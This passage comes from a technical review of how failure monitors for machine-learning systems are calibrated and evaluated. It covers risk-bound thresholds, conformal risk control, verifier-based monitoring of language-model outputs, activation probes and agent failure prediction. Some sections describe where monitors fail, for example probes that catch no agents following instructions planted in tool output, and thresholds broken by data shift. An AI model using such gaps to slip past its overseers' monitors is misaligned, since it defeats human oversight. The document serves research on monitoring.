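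Jürgens and colleagues applied the algorithm to a much less accurate system, which identifies molecules from mass spectra by ranking candidate structures. The right molecule came first for only 13% of spectra and was among the top 20 for 48%. At a target risk of 50%, the system could keep up to 87% of spectra when a top-20 result counted as correct, but only a small share when the right molecule had to come first. The achieved risk was below the target at every point they tested. However, their 17,556 test spectra come from only 2,998 molecules. If spectra of the same molecule tend to fail together, there are fewer independent cases than the number used in the binomial formula, and the true bound is wider.

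### Targets, bounds and achieved error rates

Dividing δ by the number of rounds is fully justified only for thresholds fixed in advance, but selection with guaranteed risk uses the labels to choose the next threshold. Gogulapati avoids this problem in *ShiftGuard* by listing every candidate rule before using any calibration labels. The 315 rules combine five failure scores, 21 thresholds for each score and three calibration set sizes. Each rule's bound has an error probability of 0.05 / 315, so all 315 bounds hold together with 95% confidence.

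Testing so many rules means that a threshold from this list needs 171 accepted predictions without an error to certify a 5% risk, compared with 59 for a single prespecified threshold. The table shows the results for entropy, one of the best scores, at a 5% target.

| Calibration images | Accepted in calibration (errors) | Upper bound | Test coverage | Test error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 178 (0) | 4.80% | 70.8% | 0.65% |
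| 500 | 401 (4) | 4.22% | 80.6% | 1.30% |
| 1,000 | 846 (15) | 4.03% | 84.8% | 2.05% |

The test error rate is far below the target in every row, so the monitor rejects many predictions that it could have accepted. A looser entropy threshold, certified for a 10% target, accepted 94.0% of the test images with an error rate of 4.45%, still below 5%. Even with 1,000 calibration images, requiring proof that the risk is under 5% therefore lowered coverage by about nine percentage points.

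Scarce data limits a weaker score more, because each extra error raises the bound. The score based on distance inside the network had no threshold that could be certified at the 5% target with 250 or 500 images, and it reached only 62.0% coverage with 1,000. All these figures come from one trained network.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control, from Angelopoulos and colleagues, gives a weaker guarantee but needs less data. It limits the average risk over all the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn, rather than limiting the risk with high confidence for the set actually drawn.

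The method needs a loss between 0 and 1 that can only move in one direction as the threshold changes. A false alarm qualifies, with a loss of 1 if a correct prediction raises an alarm and 0 if it doesn't, because lowering the threshold never removes an alarm. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, give the general rule. For n calibration cases and a target ε, the engineer chooses the threshold with the most alarms that still satisfies

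(n / (n + 1)) × average loss + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε

If k of n correct predictions raise an alarm, the condition becomes (k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε. The added 1 counts the next, unseen prediction. That prediction is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the joint ranking, so its chance of landing among the top k + 1 is (k + 1) / (n + 1). This requires the calibration and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

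For a 5% target, the weaker guarantee needs only 19 correct predictions, while a limit at 95% confidence needs 59. The table shows what the weaker guarantee means for a single calibration set.

| Correct predictions | Alarms allowed for 5% on average | Chance that the true rate is above 5% | Alarms allowed for 5% at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 38% | no threshold |
| 59 | 2 | 43% | 0 |
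| 100 | 4 | 44% | 1 |
| 372 | 17 | 41% | 11 |

With the average guarantee, roughly four thresholds in ten give a false-alarm rate above the target, though with 372 cases the excess is usually small. That may suit a company that runs hundreds of monitors and cares about their total number of false alarms. A hospital with one monitor has more reason to accept the drawbacks of the confidence limit.

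This rule can use generalized risk as its loss, because a stricter monitor can only reduce the number of silent failures. It cannot use selective risk, which can rise or fall as the monitor rejects more predictions.

### Monitoring a language model while it writes

Schirmer and colleagues tested both kinds of guarantee on monitors that read a language model's output as it appears. A second model, the verifier, scores the output after every step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score indicates too much risk. They compared two calibrated thresholds, one from conformal risk control and one from a confidence limit (such as 95%), with two versions of e-valuator, a more complex method that trains a separate estimator for each step and accumulates evidence across steps.

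They used three measures:

- The false-alarm rate is the share of safe outputs with an alarm at any step.
- Power is the share of unsafe outputs with an alarm at any step, which is the detection rate for whole outputs.
- Detection delay is the share of the output that had appeared by the time of the alarm, averaged over the unsafe outputs that the monitor caught.

Because the false-alarm rate covers whole outputs, the calibrated threshold already allows for the accumulation of false alarms over many checks.

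One experiment used step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, where "unsafe" meant that the final answer was wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. Both simple thresholds kept false alarms within their targets. One version of e-valuator exceeded its 5% and 10% targets on Mistral, although it is supposed to guarantee them. E-valuator had higher power in some comparisons, but the simple thresholds raised alarms earlier, about halfway through the solution. The average delay leaves out missed outputs, so some of e-valuator's later alarms may be for difficult cases that the simple thresholds missed.

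A guarantee on false alarms also can't make up for a weak verifier. Power was close to 1 on a collection of harmful and harmless text, with a verifier trained for that task, but stayed below 0.8 on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, with a general-purpose verifier. For Mistral's mathematics, Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the verifier with the lowest probability that the model had given to any word fragment in each step. Power then fell from over 0.9 to about 0.5 at a false-alarm target of 30%, although the guarantee on false alarms still held.

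The same procedures can limit misses instead when calibrated on unsafe outputs. In the mathematics experiment, the miss rate stayed at its target, but strict targets caused many false alarms. A single threshold determines both rates, so an operator who sets it to guarantee one cannot also choose the other.

### Activation probes on four benchmarks

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states, its activations, to predict something about the input or about what the model will do. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested whether probes with good AUROCs also make good monitors at limited false-alarm rates. The positive class differs by benchmark:

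- In Models Under Pressure, it is an input that describes a high-stakes situation.
- In LASR, it is a request that the model will refuse.
- In AgentDojo, it is an attempt in which an agent, a language model that uses tools, will follow instructions planted in a tool's output.
- In ST-WebAgentBench, it is a web task that an agent will fail.

For each benchmark, Gao compared a monitor that uses only visible information, one that uses activations and one that uses both. Gao set the thresholds at 95% confidence from the ranked calibration scores, as in the calculation that gives 59 cases, and then measured the achieved rates on test data.

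| Benchmark and monitor | AUROC | Negative calibration cases | 5% target: false alarms / detection | 10% target: false alarms / detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, joint | 0.957 | 69 | 0.7% / 64% | 2.3% / 74% |
| LASR, joint | 0.935 | 372 | 2.4% / 72% | 9.1% / 78% |
| AgentDojo, activations | 0.803 | 100 | 0% / 5% | 18.7% / 53% |
| AgentDojo, joint | 0.799 | 100 | 0% / 3% | 20.0% / 58% |
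| AgentDojo, averaged activations | 0.922 | 100 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 11% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, activations | 0.874 | 23 | no threshold | no threshold |

The two monitors with the highest AUROCs still miss 36% and 28% of positives at the 5% false-alarm target. On Models Under Pressure, this is partly because the calibration set had only 69 cases. The threshold had to be the highest calibration score, which kept the false-alarm rate below a fifth of what was allowed. LASR had plenty of cases, and the misses there occur because positive and negative scores overlap. When Gao set the activation monitor's 5% threshold on LASR without a safety margin, detection rose only from 72% to 75%.

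Activations may still be useful despite these results. At the 5% target on Models Under Pressure, the joint monitor detected 64% of positives, compared with 38% for the monitor that used only visible text. On LASR, the figures were 72% and 61%. Some LASR test requests also occur in the training data, but on the 762 that don't, the joint monitor detected 71% of positives at the 5% target.

The most serious failures occurred on AgentDojo, where each case is one task that the agent attempted ten times. A case counts as a false alarm if any safe attempt triggers an alarm, and as a detection if any unsafe attempt does. Of the 82 test cases, 75 contain at least one safe attempt and 38 contain at least one unsafe attempt, so 31 contain both.

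The monitor that averages activations over the whole request, which Gao had designated as secondary before the test, had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% target. Its threshold was the second-highest of 100 calibration scores, and no unsafe attempt in the test scored above it. The AUROC compares single attempts and the detection rate counts cases, but the detection rate would be zero in either unit. Gao had planned for at least 40 positive cases and therefore calls the test too small. Even so, missing all 38 puts the detection rate below 7.6% at 95% confidence.

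At the 10% target, the main activation monitor and the joint monitor failed in the opposite direction, with false alarms in 14 and 15 of the 75 cases, respectively. On the calibration data, the activation monitor's false-alarm rate had a 95% upper confidence bound of 8.9%. If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would be only 0.17%. A difference between the two sets of tasks is therefore a much better explanation than bad luck. Gao used different user tasks in the two sets, which makes the test realistic because a deployed agent also encounters new tasks.

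The pooled rate also hid differences between kinds of task. At the 5% target, the monitor of visible information raised false alarms in 2.7% of all cases but in 14.3% of those involving the messaging program Slack. Neither figure is precise, because there were so few cases of each kind.

On ST-WebAgentBench, Gao's procedure had only 23 negative calibration cases, but it needed 59 for a 5% limit and 29 for a 10% limit. It therefore set no threshold and raised no alarms. Reporting this as a false-alarm rate of zero would be misleading.

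Training a monitor for the range of false-alarm rates in which it will operate may improve it. In an exploratory experiment on LASR, training for rates up to 10% lowered the activation monitor's AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% target, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao had already seen the test results when trying this, and a similar attempt for the 5% target reduced detection from 72% to 57%, so the benefit needs to be confirmed on new data.

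### When the data change

All these guarantees assume that future predictions resemble the calibration data. Although *ShiftGuard* is named for changes in the data, Gogulapati used only clean CIFAR-10 images and states that its certificates do not extend to images changed by blur, noise or other conditions. AgentDojo is therefore the better evidence here of how a change can affect a threshold.

Strict limits are fragile, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the failure scores of correct predictions follow a Gaussian distribution, and a dirty camera lens raises them all by half a standard deviation.

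| Intended false-alarm rate | Rate after the change | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 2.5 times |
| 1% | 3.4% | 3.4 times |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 4.8 times |

If the scores of failures rise by the same amount, the ranking within the new images is as good as before, so AUROC doesn't change. A benchmark that reports only AUROC on blurred images wouldn't show the problem. More calibration data from the clean camera wouldn't help either, because it would only make the estimate of the old rate more precise.

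If failures become more common but the scores of failures and of correct predictions keep the same distributions, guaranteed limits on the false-alarm rate and the miss rate still hold, because each rate concerns only one of the two groups. A guaranteed limit on selective risk no longer holds, because selective risk also depends on how common failures are. The monitor from the first example, with a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 6.8%, has a selective risk of 1.7% when 5% of predictions are failures. If that share doubles to 10% and the monitor's two rates stay the same, its selective risk rises to 3.5%.

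An operator can quickly notice a rise in false alarms if people review the alarms. With 9,500 correct predictions a day, the dirty lens would increase false alarms from 475 to about 1,200 a day. Extra misses raise no alarms, so the operator has to label a random sample of accepted predictions to find them. To confirm at 95% confidence that no more than 1% of accepted predictions are wrong, the sample needs at least 299 predictions with no errors among them. The operator needs a new sample each time conditions may have changed.

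## How failure labels and test sets distort the scores

An evaluator must decide which test cases count as failures before calculating any of these measures. A different decision changes the AUROC, the AURC and the detection rate, even though the failure scores and the inputs stay the same. Some mixtures of test cases also make a weak failure predictor look strong.

### Wrong predictions, unusual inputs and harm

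In the earlier sections, "failure" mostly meant a wrong prediction. Many researchers instead test whether a score detects inputs unlike the training data, and an engineer may care only about errors that lead to harm.

Suppose a car's classifier reads 100 road signs. Snow covers 20 of them, and the training data contained no snow. The classifier misreads 6 of the snowy signs and 4 of the 80 clear ones. Two of these ten errors, one on a snowy sign and one on a clear sign, make the car drive dangerously fast. A snow detector raises an alarm for every snowy sign, and an error detector raises one for every misread sign.

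| Positive class | Snow detector: detected / false alarms | Error detector: detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Misread signs | 6 of 10 / 14 of 90 | 10 of 10 / 0 of 90 |
| Snowy signs | 20 of 20 / 0 of 80 | 6 of 20 / 4 of 80 |
| Signs that led to dangerous speed | 1 of 2 / 19 of 98 | 2 of 2 / 8 of 98 |

The error detector finds errors perfectly, but its detection rate is only 30% when snowy signs are the positive class. It accepts 14 snowy signs that the classifier reads correctly, and each counts as a miss. Its AUROC drops from 1 to 0.63. The snow detector's AUROC is 1 for detecting snowy signs and 0.72 for detecting misread signs.

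The harm an error causes also depends on the rest of the system. A misread speed limit does no damage in a traffic jam, so the same monitor can get different scores in two cars.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested how many errors a perfect detector of unusual inputs would catch. They simulated the detector by using their knowledge of which test images were unusual. The unusual images came from 27 sets, which contained unknown classes, altered images (such as blurred ones) or images changed deliberately to fool the network. The classifier was bound to get every image from an unknown class wrong, but the perfect detector still caught less than 93% of the errors in half of the experiments with these images, because it accepted every error on a familiar image. On the altered images, it missed more errors and rejected many correct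 predictions.

The 93% figure depends on the share of test images that belong to unknown classes. If a classifier gets 5% of familiar images wrong, the perfect detector catches 95% of the errors when half of all images belong to unknown classes, but 17% when only 1% do.

Any cutoff between familiar and unusual inputs would also be arbitrary. In one example from Guérin and colleagues, doubling the brightness of CIFAR-10 images lowered a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, and quadrupling it lowered accuracy to 37.9%. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) reports the same difficulty with networks that outline organs and tumours in scans. The networks did well on some scans from changed conditions but failed on several familiar ones.

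Many detectors measure an input's unusualness only indirectly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that they test whether the input produces atypical values inside the network or an unconfident prediction. An unfamiliar input may do neither.

Guérin and colleagues recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch, on test sets that include unusual inputs. This is the better choice for a monitor that watches a classifier, because an evaluator with labelled data can count the classifier's errors directly.

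### Four research fields with one aim

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, examined four fields that all claim to make classifiers safer by catching their errors:

- Misclassification detection measures how well a score separates errors from correct predictions, usually by AUROC.
- Out-of-distribution detection measures how well a score separates unusual inputs from familiar ones.
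- Selective classification measures risk and coverage.
- Predictive uncertainty quantification uses log loss or the Brier score.

One of the three pitfalls Jaeger and colleagues list is that the fields use incompatible metrics, so researchers rarely compare methods across fields. Some of these metrics also don't account for changes to the classifier. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors in 1,000 predictions, and its failure predictor has an AUROC of 0.80. A new training method causes another 100 errors, all with very high failure scores. AUROC rises to about 0.90, although the classifier now makes twice as many errors.

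The tests also leave out most causes of failure. Researchers in three of the fields test almost entirely on data like the training data, and those in out-of-distribution detection test only on new classes. Few tests cover inputs that differ from the training data but that a classifier can still get right, such as blurred images, images from a different hospital's scanner or photos of an unfamiliar breed of dog.

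The remaining pitfall is counting unusual inputs as failures whether or not the classifier gets them wrong. Jaeger and colleagues accept this for anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier with errors to count, but most of the papers they criticise do have a classifier.

The FD-Shifts benchmark compares methods from all four fields. It has six image datasets, including tissue slides and photographs from wildlife cameras, and tests the methods on familiar images, corrupted images, unfamiliar kinds of a known class and new classes. The main metric is AURC, which some of the benchmark's creators later rejected in favour of AUGRC.

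None of the published methods tested beat the softmax baseline across the whole range. The table compares the baseline with Mahalanobis distance, a leading out-of-distribution score that measures how far the network's internal representation of an input lies from those of the training data. Both use a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100.

| Test images | Softmax, AURC × 1,000 | Mahalanobis distance, AURC × 1,000 |
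|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Unfamiliar kinds of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| Corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

Mahalanobis distance is better on two of the three sets of new classes and worse everywhere else. Jaeger and colleagues removed the errors on familiar images from the tests with new classes. This isolates the effect of new classes, but a deployed monitor has to catch both kinds of error.

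They write that softmax, either plain or averaged over dropout, was best or close to best on all familiar test sets and on every kind of change except new classes. Their results on the tissue slides are less favourable to softmax. ConfidNet, which learns to estimate the probability of the true class, had an AURC of 5.04 on familiar slides, compared with 10.1 for plain softmax and 6.93 for the dropout version (all × 1,000). It also did better on slides from changed conditions. Results on this dataset varied a lot between training runs, so the exception may not be reliable.

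Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can lower the softmax baseline's score. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, 32-bit arithmetic caused rounding errors for about 82% of the images, and many of their top probabilities became exactly 1. The resulting ties lowered the baseline's AUROC from 94.9% in 64-bit arithmetic to 85.9%. A new score could therefore appear to beat the baseline by nine points only because of rounding.

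### Whether the softmax result has held up

Other tests on medical images also show that softmax is hard to beat, but that it can still be inadequate. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022), which mostly kept the classifier the same when comparing scores, found that no advanced score consistently beat the softmax baseline across datasets. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) tested scores on four biomedical tasks and found that none could reliably prevent silent failures.

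*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) also supports the exception for new classes. It mixed ImageNet photographs with images of unknown classes and found that, for most scores, including softmax, rejecting more predictions did not steadily reduce the error rate among the rest.

Some simple changes improve on plain softmax. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, tested 84 ImageNet classifiers. For many of them, confidence scores separated errors from correct predictions much worse than the classifiers' accuracy would suggest. Dividing each input's raw outputs by a measure of their overall size, then using the largest result as the confidence score, fixed this. In Shin and Kim's own tests, their distance-based method matched or beat softmax in 382 of 385 comparisons on changed data, measured by excess AURC.

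By contrast, Gogulapati found that adding a distance measured inside the network to softmax confidence and entropy made errors harder to detect, though this was for one network on clean images. Overall, the evidence supports using softmax as the baseline a new score has to beat, but no longer supports the claim that nothing beats it, especially for classifiers whose softmax ranking is unusually poor.

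### How pooling inflates AUROC

Even with correct failure labels, AUROC can be misleading when a test set pools easy and hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software repair in which an agent attempts two tasks ten times each, failing the easy task once and the hard task nine times. Every run of the easy task gets a failure score of 0.1 and every run of the hard task gets 0.9, so the scores contain no information about what happened during a run.

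There are ten failed runs and ten successful ones, which make 100 pairs.

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Credit towards AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 81 | 81 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 90 / 100 = 0.90. Within either task it is 0.50, so the score is useless for deciding which of the ten runs to stop.

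In general, if w is the share of pairs that come from the same task, then

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

Here w is 0.18, and the cross-task AUROC is 81 / 82 = 0.988. With 500 tasks that all have the same number of runs, w would be 1/500 if their failure rates were equal and even smaller if they differed. The pooled AUROC on a large benchmark can therefore give almost no information about single runs.

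### Two studies of software agents

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed about 164,000 recorded runs, mostly of software tasks. The same model had attempted many of the tasks several times. Their within-task AUROC compares only runs by the same model on the same task. The table shows the results for three Llama 3 models. The first four rows are for a predictor that reads the beginning of a run, and the last row is for one that uses only the model's failure rate on the task. A turn is one step by the agent.

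| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Failure rate on the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |

A task's failure rate gives by far the best pooled AUROC, although it uses no information about the current run. For the pooled figure, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues scored each run by the failure rate of the task's other runs. Within a task, this would give an AUROC of 0, because leaving out a failed run's own outcome lowers its score below that of every successful run. For the within-task figure, they therefore gave every run of a task the same score, which makes the AUROC 0.500 by construction.

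The predictor that reads the run gains some information about it, but slowly. In a fixed group of runs that all reached ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the improvement is not only due to shorter runs dropping out of the later rows. For a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder, within-task AUROC stayed at about 0.50 for the first twenty turns, while pooled AUROC was 0.66 to 0.67. A published monitor, EarlyEval, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on the same data before the agent had done anything.

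Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found that some tests use information a monitor wouldn't have in use. Researchers sometimes test a monitor a quarter of the way through each run, but nobody knows when that is until the run ends. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.630 there and 0.566 after a fixed number of turns that covered a similar amount of the run. Predicting failure from the run's final length alone gave 0.614, so much of the advantage probably came from knowing how long the run would last.

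They then replayed recorded runs to test whether stopping unpromising ones would leave more of a fixed budget for other tasks. In one set of runs, stopping began to help only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, and early monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55. Using past failure rates to choose which tasks to attempt helped much more. At the smallest budget for one model, the agent solved 162 tasks this way, compared with 53 when it took the tasks in turn.

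*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) shows that comparing runs of the same task isn't enough if different models produced them. The study used 3,492 runs by seven models on 500 software issues, with one attempt per model at each issue. In 99.66% of the pairs of one failed and one successful run, the two runs were on different issues. The table gives results for runs still in progress after 20 steps. Its last two columns split the same-issue pairs by whether the failed run came from the model with the lower or the higher overall success rate.

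| Score | Pooled AUROC | Same issue | Weaker model failed | Stronger model failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue difficulty for 16 other models | 0.924 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Model's overall failure rate | 0.567 | 0.724 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Predictor that reads the run so far | 0.630 | 0.610 | 0.687 | 0.416 |

The predictor had probably learned to recognise the models' styles of working rather than signs that a run was going wrong. Its AUROC for runs on the same issue was 0.610, but when the stronger model failed and the weaker one succeeded, it ranked the pair correctly less than half the time. Adding its score to a baseline of issue difficulty and model identity changed pooled AUROC by an amount statistically equivalent to zero in all 18 versions tested.

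Shi and Assunção apply the same reasoning to switching models after a predicted failure. The best of the seven models solved 76.8% of the issues, while 86.8% were solved by at least one model. Chance can produce such a gap, so the gap alone doesn't show that different models suit different issues. If one model has a 70% chance of solving each issue and another has a 60% chance, at least one of them succeeds 88% of the time, but at least one of two runs of the better model would succeed 91% of the time. In simulations that ranked the models in the same order of ability on every issue, the gap was about as large as the real one.

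The two studies propose several tests that researchers could adopt:

- Report within-task AUROC and the share of same-task pairs next to pooled AUROC.
- Compare the predictor with scores that never use the run's content, such as task difficulty, model identity and the number of steps so far.
- Use only information available at the moment of prediction.
- Compare any apparent benefit of switching models with what chance would produce, and check it on new runs.
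- Judge an alarm by whether the resulting action repairs the failure, with the same budget or number of attempts for every method.

The studies share an author, so they aren't fully independent. Most of their predictors were fairly simple, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe the early signal as weak rather than absent. But the arithmetic of pooling doesn't depend on how good the predictors are, and it applies to any benchmark whose tasks differ in difficulty.

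### What carries over to ordinary classifiers

Most image classifiers always give the same answer for the same image, so their errors don't vary from run to run. The only purpose of a failure predictor for these classifiers is to recognise difficult inputs. For example, a doctor who can review only some of the scans should see the difficult ones first.

Pooling also affects the AUROC when the inputs fall into groups with different error rates. Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 classifier correctly identified 83.7% of cats and 97.1% of automobiles. The test set has 1,000 images of each, so the classifier made 163 errors on cats and 29 on automobiles. A score with one high value for every cat and one low value for every automobile would have an AUROC of 0.69 on these 2,000 images, although it doesn't separate misclassified cats from correctly classified ones.

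Whether that is a fault depends on who acts on the alarms. If one team reviews scans from ten hospitals, it helps to know that one hospital's scanner produces more errors. If each hospital reviews only its own scans, knowing this doesn't help it choose which ones to review, and the evaluator should calculate AUROC separately for each hospital. In either case, a score based only on the hospital or the predicted class is a simple baseline, and a failure predictor that barely beats it has learned little about individual inputs.

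### Wrong reference labels

An evaluator identifies failures by comparing predictions with reference labels. When a label is wrong, a correct prediction counts as a failure, as with the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images that had a large effect on AURC.

Suppose a classifier makes 500 errors in 10,000 predictions, and 1% of the reference labels are wrong at random. About 95 of the 9,500 correct predictions then count as failures. Even a perfect failure predictor can only rank these 95 at random among the other correct predictions, so its measured AUROC is

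(500 × 1 + 95 × 0.5) / 595 = 0.92

If a better classifier makes only 100 errors, the same share of wrong labels adds 99 false failures, and the perfect predictor's AUROC drops to 0.75. A test set that was accurate enough for an older classifier may therefore be too inaccurate for a newer one. In practice, wrong labels often belong to ambiguous images, on which the classifier may also be less confident, so the AUROC could drop less.

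Labels for software tasks have similar problems. Shi and Assunção excluded two sets of runs because identical records had conflicting outcomes. Their seven models all failed the same 64 of the 500 issues, and these 64 account for 45% of all failures. If an automatic test for one of these issues rejects correct solutions, every model fails it and the issue looks difficult.

An evaluator can estimate the effect of wrong labels by adding more. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues changed known shares of the success labels, retrained their predictor and measured how far its AUROC fell. They concluded that the mislabelling they had observed was too rare to hide a within-task AUROC of about 0.60, although it could hide a smaller effect.

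### Test cases that fail together

The usual formulas for confidence intervals treat every test case as independent. Twenty scans of the same patient, or successive images from one camera, often fail together and so contain less information than the same number of unrelated cases. If a test has n cases in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group, then for estimating a failure rate it is worth about

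n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. Take 1,000 scans from 50 patients, with 20 scans each, a failure rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.3. They are worth about 149 independent scans. The usual 95% interval runs from 8.1% to 11.9%, but one that accounts for the correlation runs from about 5% to 15%.

One remedy is to resample whole groups instead of single cases when calculating an interval. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues resampled all runs by the same model on the same task together. In their test of whether a model's internal states predict failure, only 142 such groups contained both a failure and a success. The standard error of within-task AUROC was 0.019, so they could rule out values of about 0.554 or higher but could not distinguish 0.53 from chance.

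Even these intervals may be too narrow for the benchmark with 17 models. It has 2,269 combinations of model and task but only 134 tasks, and a task that is hard for one model is often hard for others. In another dataset, the success rates of two models on the same 500 tasks had a correlation of 0.86. Resampling the 134 tasks, each with all its runs by every model, would be a safer way to estimate how well a failure predictor would work on new tasks.

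## Safety gained and availability lost in the whole system

Because the harm done by an error or a false alarm depends on the rest of the system, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, compare the whole system with and without its monitor, using three measures:

- Safety gain is the amount of hazard that the monitor removes.
- Residual hazard is the amount that remains.
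- Availability cost is the part of its task that the system no longer performs because of the monitor.

### The safety return and the mission return

The measures need two scores for every step of a run. The safety reward scores how safe the situation is, and the mission reward scores how well the system is doing its job. For a prediction at step t in a run of T steps, the safety return adds up the safety rewards of all later steps:

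safety return = Σ r(zₖ), summed over k = t + 1, …, T

Here zₖ is the state of the system and its surroundings at step k, and r is the safety reward. The mission return is the same sum with the mission reward in place of r. Both returns depend on the prediction and on whether the monitor raises an alarm, because these affect what the system does next.

Write S for the safety return and M for the mission return. Averaged over the test inputs,

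safety gain = average of (S with monitor − S without monitor)

residual hazard = average of (S with perfect predictions − S with monitor)

availability cost = average of (M without monitor − M with monitor)

When the first two are added, the return with the monitor cancels out:

safety gain + residual hazard = average of (S with perfect predictions − S without monitor)

The right-hand side is the hazard of the unmonitored system. It is the same for every monitor, so ranking the monitors of one system by safety gain or by residual hazard gives the same order. Neither measure counts accidents that would happen even with perfect predictions.

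Suppose a delivery robot makes 100 trips. Without a monitor, it collides on 10 trips and completes 90. With a monitor, it collides on 4, stops early on 26 and completes 70. If a trip without a collision has a safety return of 1 and a completed trip has a mission return of 1, the safety gain is 0.06, the residual hazard is 0.04 and the availability cost is 0.20. The safety gain and residual hazard add up to the original hazard of 0.10.

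### Detection and false-alarm rates as a special case

In plain classification, every accepted error does the same harm and every false alarm costs the same. The safety return is then 0 for a wrong prediction that the monitor accepts and 1 otherwise. The mission return is 0 for a correct prediction that raises an alarm and 1 otherwise. With failure prevalence π, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f,

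safety gain = πd

residual hazard = π(1 − d)

availability cost = (1 − π)f

The monitor that catches 350 of 500 failures among 10,000 predictions, with 650 false alarms, has a safety gain of 0.035, a residual hazard of 0.015 and an availability cost of 0.065. Its residual hazard equals its generalized risk. Safety gain and availability cost add up to 0.10, the share of predictions that raise an alarm.

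The measures add information only when the returns reflect the consequences of particular errors. Guerin and colleagues point out that misreading a stop sign as a 30 limit is worse than misreading a 30 limit as a 20 limit. Suppose a classifier misreads 10 of 100 signs. One is a stop sign, with a harm of 1, and nine are speed limits, with a harm of 0.1 each. A monitor that catches only the stop sign detects 10% of the errors and has a safety gain of 0.010, while one that catches only the nine speed limits detects 90% of the errors but has a safety gain of 0.009.

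Selective risk can also weight errors differently, but it omits the harm that a rejection can cause. The safety return includes this harm because it measures what happens after the alarm.

### Two definitions of the task on CIFAR-10

In their first test, Guerin and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 that classified 79% of the ordinary test images correctly. They also made versions of these images with altered brightness. Their two monitors look for unusual values inside a network. One uses the classifier itself, and the other an auto-encoder, a separate network that learns to compress and reconstruct images.

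They scored the monitors under two definitions of the task. Under the first, a monitor should catch the classifier's errors.

| Monitor uses | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-encoder | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 |
| Classifier | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 |

Under the second definition, a monitor should catch the images with altered brightness, whether or not the classifier gets them wrong. The auto-encoder monitor then has a much higher safety gain than the other monitor.

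The definition can therefore change which monitor an evaluator prefers. An evaluator who cares about errors and availability might choose the classifier-based monitor, which loses half as much availability, while one who wants to catch altered images would choose the auto-encoder monitor. The auto-encoder monitor still has the higher safety gain under both definitions.

Dividing by prevalence shows that the classifier-based monitor does no better than random alarms, since it catches 0.074 / 0.325 = 23% of the errors and also rejects 0.154 / 0.675 = 23% of the correct predictions. The auto-encoder monitor is only slightly better, catching 57% of the errors and rejecting 45% of the correct predictions. In plain classification, even random alarms have a positive safety gain, so an evaluator should compare each monitor with random alarms at the same overall rate.

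### Detector errors and accidents in a simulated car

In the second test, a simulated car drives down a city street until a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. A neural network searches the camera images for pedestrians, and the car brakes if the network detects one in the danger zone ahead. The monitor stops the car if the image has too little contrast or if a detected object appears too suddenly. Guerin and colleagues ran this scenario 53 times, for 220 steps each, with faults such as smoke, sun flare and noise in the images.

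One study first counted every image in which the network missed an object or detected one that wasn't there. It then counted accidents and measured availability by how long the car kept moving.

| What counts as a failure | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error by the detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| An accident | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor looks good when judged on individual images, catching 76% of the detector's errors with false alarms on about 9% of the other images. But in the whole system, it prevents only half of the accidents and takes away most of the car's driving time.

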